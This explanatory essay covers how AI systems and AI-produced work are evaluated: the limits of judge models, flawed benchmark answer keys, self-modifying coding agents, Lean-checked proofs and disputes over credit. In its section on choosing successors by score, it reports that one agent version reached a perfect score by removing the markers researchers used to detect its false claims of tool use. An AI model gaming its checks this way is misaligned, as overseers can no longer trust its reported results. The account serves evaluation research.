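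Self-preference doesn't always distort comparisons. In the study of saturated benchmarks, excluding cases where a judge assessed its own work didn't change the results.

### How much expert checking a judge can save

A developer can correct for a judge's bias by having experts check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of them and pass 75%, while the judge passes 82% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is about 7 points too high, so a better estimate of the model's accuracy is 73%.

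Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this method can save at most half of the expert checking if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, however many verdicts the judge gives.

A few lines of algebra show why. Suppose the model is right on a share b of the questions. The number of answers that experts must check depends on how uncertain each answer is, which statisticians measure by the variance, b(1 − b). Once the judge has given its verdict, the chance that the answer is right changes to r, and the variance becomes r(1 − r). The judge therefore stretches the experts' work by a factor of at most

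b(1 − b) ÷ [average of r(1 − r)].

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with a random sample of checked answers.

Now suppose someone has to guess whether each answer is right, and knows only the judge's verdict. He could follow the verdict, reverse it, call every answer right or call every answer wrong. Calling every answer right gives an error rate of 1 − b. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, none of the other rules does better. So the average of the smaller of r and 1 − r, which is the error rate of the best guess, is exactly 1 − b. The larger of the two is always at least a half, so r(1 − r) must average at least (1 − b)/2. The factor is therefore at most

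b(1 − b) ÷ [(1 − b)/2] = 2b,

which can never exceed 2.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge flags 200 as wrong, including all 100 that really are. The judge is also right about 900 answers. All 800 answers it passed are right, and half of the 200 it flagged are wrong. The average variance within these two groups is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for all the answers together, so checking 100 answers is as informative as checking 180 would be without the judge.

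In experiments on a general-knowledge test and on comparisons of chatbots, the factor was usually well below 2. It exceeded 2 mainly when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit rises if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the expert work needed by a factor of up to 4. Many proofs and programs are probably easier to check than to write, so the limit is less of a problem for them than for general knowledge.

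A developer who relies on the judge alone can end up choosing the worse system. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and uses its answers as the key. One candidate gets the same 80 right and five more, while a better one gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The first scores 95 and the second only 85, because the judge counts every extra question they solve as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that if every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks them in reverse order. With a real judge, Llama 3 70B, the ranking of ten leading models was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

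### Benchmarks with wrong answers

Even a benchmark with a fixed answer key depends on the people who wrote the key, and the AI systems being tested may now know more than those people did. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, with programs that test whether an AI system's code solves them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models had often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

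That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution that differed from what their writers expected, an excellent programmer might score only 84%. A model could score higher by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the published solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score among the best models may reflect a better memory.

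In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Some of these errors may not have changed the answer, but where the answer key was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly lost the point.

Errors in an answer key matter more as candidates improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a candidate is right 60% of the time, only about 7% of the answers marked wrong are really correct. If a candidate is right 98% of the time, about 71% are, so a test that can separate beginners can be nearly useless for choosing between two experts.

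### Choosing successors by their scores

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so later systems use test results instead. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues describe a coding agent that edits its own program, while the language model inside it stays the same.

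The system tests each new version of the agent on a coding benchmark and keeps every version that still works. It then picks versions to modify, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the best score on tasks from SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only the current leader would have discarded them.

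Selecting by score also rewards anything else that raises the score. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, reports that the agent with the best score may not have the best descendants. The researchers therefore judge an agent by the combined results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its two descendants solve 48 and 49, while agent B solves 45 and its descendants solve 52 and 56. Agent B is the better one to build on, despite its lower score. The researchers report that their method produced better coding agents than earlier methods, with less computing time.

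Judging a coding agent by its descendants, the later agents derived from it, is similar to recognising a breakthrough, whose importance depends on what other people later build on it. Scientists may wait decades to learn whether a breakthrough is important, whereas a coding agent can have descendants within hours. But the descendants are tested on the same benchmark, so the method can still favour a family of agents that is good at passing faulty tests.

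Anthropic also uses its own AI models to judge how much of its AI research and development is led by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reports that these models rated Claude as leading 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

A rater that was equally generous in both months would have inflated the February figure too, so generosity alone couldn't explain the increase. But newer models might write plans and reports that sound more like a leader's, and a rater from the same family might be especially ready to credit them. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. About 820 ratings would put the August figure within three percentage points. Even an accurate figure would show only who led the work, not whether it was good.

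### Where judge models resemble human judges

Judge models have many of the same weaknesses as people. They judge most accurately on tasks they could do themselves, and they tend to favour answers that match their own. They also rely on signs of quality that can fail when something new appears. In late 2024, some judge models underrated reasoning models, much as geologists had underrated Wegener's theory of continental drift.

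AI candidates are much easier to test than human ones, though. A developer can give two models identical tasks as often as it likes, whereas two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient. Small differences in skill can take thousands of results to detect, as with the weather forecasters who said 70% and 72%. A human expert might need years to produce that many, but copies of a model could do it in a day if the developer had enough new tasks. The tasks need to be new because repeating the same 500 would show only which model was better at those 500.

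Judge models are also easier to test than human reviewers. A developer can remove the candidates' names, swap the order of the answers, and run the judge again with no record of its first verdict. Checking a judge model's consistency this way costs almost nothing, whereas NeurIPS had to recruit a second set of reviewers to check the consistency of its decisions.

But consistency can be misleading. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses 2,160 recorded simulated conversations in which AI agents served the customers of an airline or a shop and could change the company's database. A judge model read each conversation and decided whether the agent had handled it correctly. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checked the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time.

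In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that couldn't be cancelled. The judge passed at least ten of them, probably because the conversations ended politely. A stronger judge passed six. When given the company's rules, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly. A simple program with no AI caught all 11, but it was given in advance the information about which requests called for a change.

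Asking the first judge a hundred times would hardly have helped, because it made the same mistake every time. Research funders can get more reliable scores by adding reviewers, since different people make partly different mistakes. Copies of a model make mostly the same mistakes, and models trained on similar text may too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that all came from the same model family as their judges. The paper notes that the faults it reports could therefore be specific to that family or common to judge models in general.

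Human experts also share their training, but a journal editor worried about shared mistakes can look for a referee from another country or field. A developer has only a few strong models to choose from, and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, combining the verdicts of several different models was hardly better than using one well-chosen judge.

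## How people and institutions judge discoveries made by AI

Developers can test a coding agent on old software problems by comparing its work with known solutions, but the Navier–Stokes problem had no known solution. The problem asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. It is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an unreleased AI system, that the equations can break down in a finite time.

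The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours. Hardly anyone could have judged their proof quickly by reading it, so OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof as code. The program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and ultimately from a few axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. An author could cheat by adding a convenient axiom or by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, but other people can easily search for both.

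A proof that passes without such tricks is almost certainly valid, even if its author doesn't understand it. Whether a long proof is valid used to be an esoteric question in Goldman's sense. Lean makes it nearly exoteric, because someone who can't follow any of the proof can still run the check.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written in the code. Suppose someone tries to prove the unsolved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a very short proof, since every such number is 1 plus another odd number. Somebody who knows what a prime is has to notice the mistake.

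This was less of a danger with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Alpöge had a public statement to match.

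According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its library, certified the proof the next day. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, but people had to judge only the statement and the definitions behind it.

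In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of another Clay problem. Specialists had to check for themselves that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI convened five outside physicists, who made this check and accepted the proof in November. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. They didn't need to, because Lean checks the reasoning, but a novice has to trust them that the code states the right problem. Because the code is public, specialists whom OpenAI did not choose can repeat the comparison.

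A theorem can also match one version of a problem and leave another open. The Clay institute poses the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. In its proof, an outside force drives the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, later claimed that the equations can break down without an outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked that claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared in November. A mathematician could accept OpenAI's theorem and still think a proof without the force would be the greater discovery.

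### When the paper and the code disagree

OpenAI published both a written proof of its Navier–Stokes result and the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. One lemma in the written proof bounds certain derivatives of a solution using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code needs five, so it is weaker and doesn't confirm the written lemma. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

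They use a school-level example to show how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factors

(x − 1)(x + 1)²,

which give −1 at x = 0, where the real value is 1. They asked the chatbot to put this argument into Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have thought the original argument was sound.

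Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A novice who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code if it states the right problem, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in her own work still needs a referee to read it.

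On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo presented a rival proof that he had written without AI after nearly twelve years of work. The certificate for Alpöge's proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but not that his argument is valid.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results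 without full verification.

The number of problems attempted matters a lot for proofs that haven't been checked in Lean, but not for those that pass, because a valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. Suppose the model really solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700. That would produce 74 wrong results, or about one in five of those published. Lean would catch these mistakes if someone formalised the proofs faithfully. Otherwise, specialists would have to find them one by one.

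Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. An editor could therefore reject a correct solution to a problem he cares about without sending it to reviewers.

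Specialists could estimate how reliable the unformalised papers are by checking a random sample. If they checked 60 and found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unformalised papers contain one.

Mathematicians have not yet reached a collective verdict. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel advised OpenAI on the release but had not endorsed the findings. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with the company, mainly because of how it had published the papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, as saying that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others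 can use the model. His point is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's account of how it got the proofs, but people can check the proofs without the model.

### Whether a result is new and whether it matters

A proof that passes Lean may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

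A result can also be new but less original than its announcement suggests. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A novice has no easy way to discover this, and Bloom's mistake shows how hard it can be even for a specialist to know everything others have proved.

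A proof's importance depends only partly on whether people understand it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a valid proof establishes them all even if nobody can follow it. But mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge has admitted that his own summary of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense". Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls OpenAI's proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments so well.

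The Clay institute normally waits for specialists to settle such questions. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a solution must appear in a qualifying journal, survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain wide acceptance. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete, readable account of Alpöge's proof, so under these rules he couldn't receive the prize before the end of 2028. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and the institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

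The two years are less useful for catching errors when a computer has checked the proof, but they would still give mathematicians time to find out whether the proof's ideas help with anything else.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of the 20. Anthropic suspects the system could be a new way to edit genes, but doesn't yet know what it does.

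Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Mestre worries Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

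This affects who deserves credit for finding the DNA pattern, but not whether the pattern exists, which other biologists can check in the sequences. Dated drafts could show that Mestre's group found it first, even though Anthropic announced it first. The evidence of whether Claude had learned about it from the group is in Anthropic's training data, not in the drafts.

An independent auditor could search that data for the group's sequences and unpublished text. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model it had trained before Mestre's group made its discovery. If that model found the pattern too, Claude didn't need the group's help. A failure would prove little, because the older model would also be less capable.

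Buckmaster raised a similar question about Navier–Stokes. He and Alpöge had kept drafts of closely related work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the drafts before the pair released them, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). If they stop, they will also find it harder to prove that they had an idea first.

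### Research without a proof to check

Most research can't be checked with a tool like Lean. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead asked people who had already spent months on the same questions to judge the agents' work. They chose two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

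For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would conference submissions. They gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents managed the engineering without help, but the authors criticised their judgement. The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data, and they dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this "a huge leap". The authors also found both agents' papers very hard to read. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

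The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The test also covered only two papers, and an agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one model, but they had not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

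Bias seems unlikely to explain scores this low, especially since the reviewers gave specific reasons. A fairer test would give human researchers the same six days and mix their papers with the agents', without telling the reviewers which were which. Testing could also partly settle the second question. If the original authors' detection method works on new data, the agent was wrong to conclude that no method could.

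Blind peer review avoids some of these biases, and a few AI-written papers have passed it. In 2025, one of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But a developer can now easily generate many papers, submit them all, and report only the successes. At NeurIPS in 2021, papers that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. If each AI-written paper had the same chance, a developer who submitted ten would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance.

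### AI systems as reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues also let the agents get reviews from a separate copy of the model, which read only the finished paper, as a referee would. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But it was more generous, usually giving a "weak reject", and it mixed the most serious flaws in with many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

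An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts. The agents gave its recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Human authors could do the same on purpose by asking several AI reviewers and quoting the most favorable review.

The harsher reviews agreed with the experts, but that isn't good evidence that AI reviewers can recognise quality. Both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues also point out. A better test would include some excellent papers.

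AI reviews are more useful when they identify something a person can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare OpenAI's lemma with the code, and it gave the page of the paper and the lines of code where they differed. ChatGPT's agreement was weak evidence because they had already told it what they suspected, but anyone who reads Lean can look up those lines. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, and it called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader can do little to check that verdict unless it comes with a specific error.

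Testing whether AI reviewers can spot work that later proves important would be even harder. Researchers couldn't use famous old papers, such as Mendel's on pea plants, if the model's training data described their later influence. They would need a model whose training ended before the papers appeared, or they could collect its reviews of new papers now and wait to see which papers prove important.

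### What a non-expert can check

A non-expert can check some parts of these claims but has to take others on trust.

| Claim | What a non-expert can check | What rests on expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs | Whether Lean accepts the code | Whether the code states the right problem, and what the proof explains |
| Manuscripts without a Lean version | Whether OpenAI has withdrawn or corrected them | Whether the proofs are valid, new and important |
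| The enzyme system | Whether it leads to a treatment that works | What the system does now, and who found it first |
| The agents' research papers | Whether they meet the page limit | Whether the research is any good |

In mathematics, a result that a non-expert can check is available almost immediately. For the enzyme system, such a result may take many years or never come, and even a successful treatment wouldn't settle whether Claude or Mestre's group deserved the credit.
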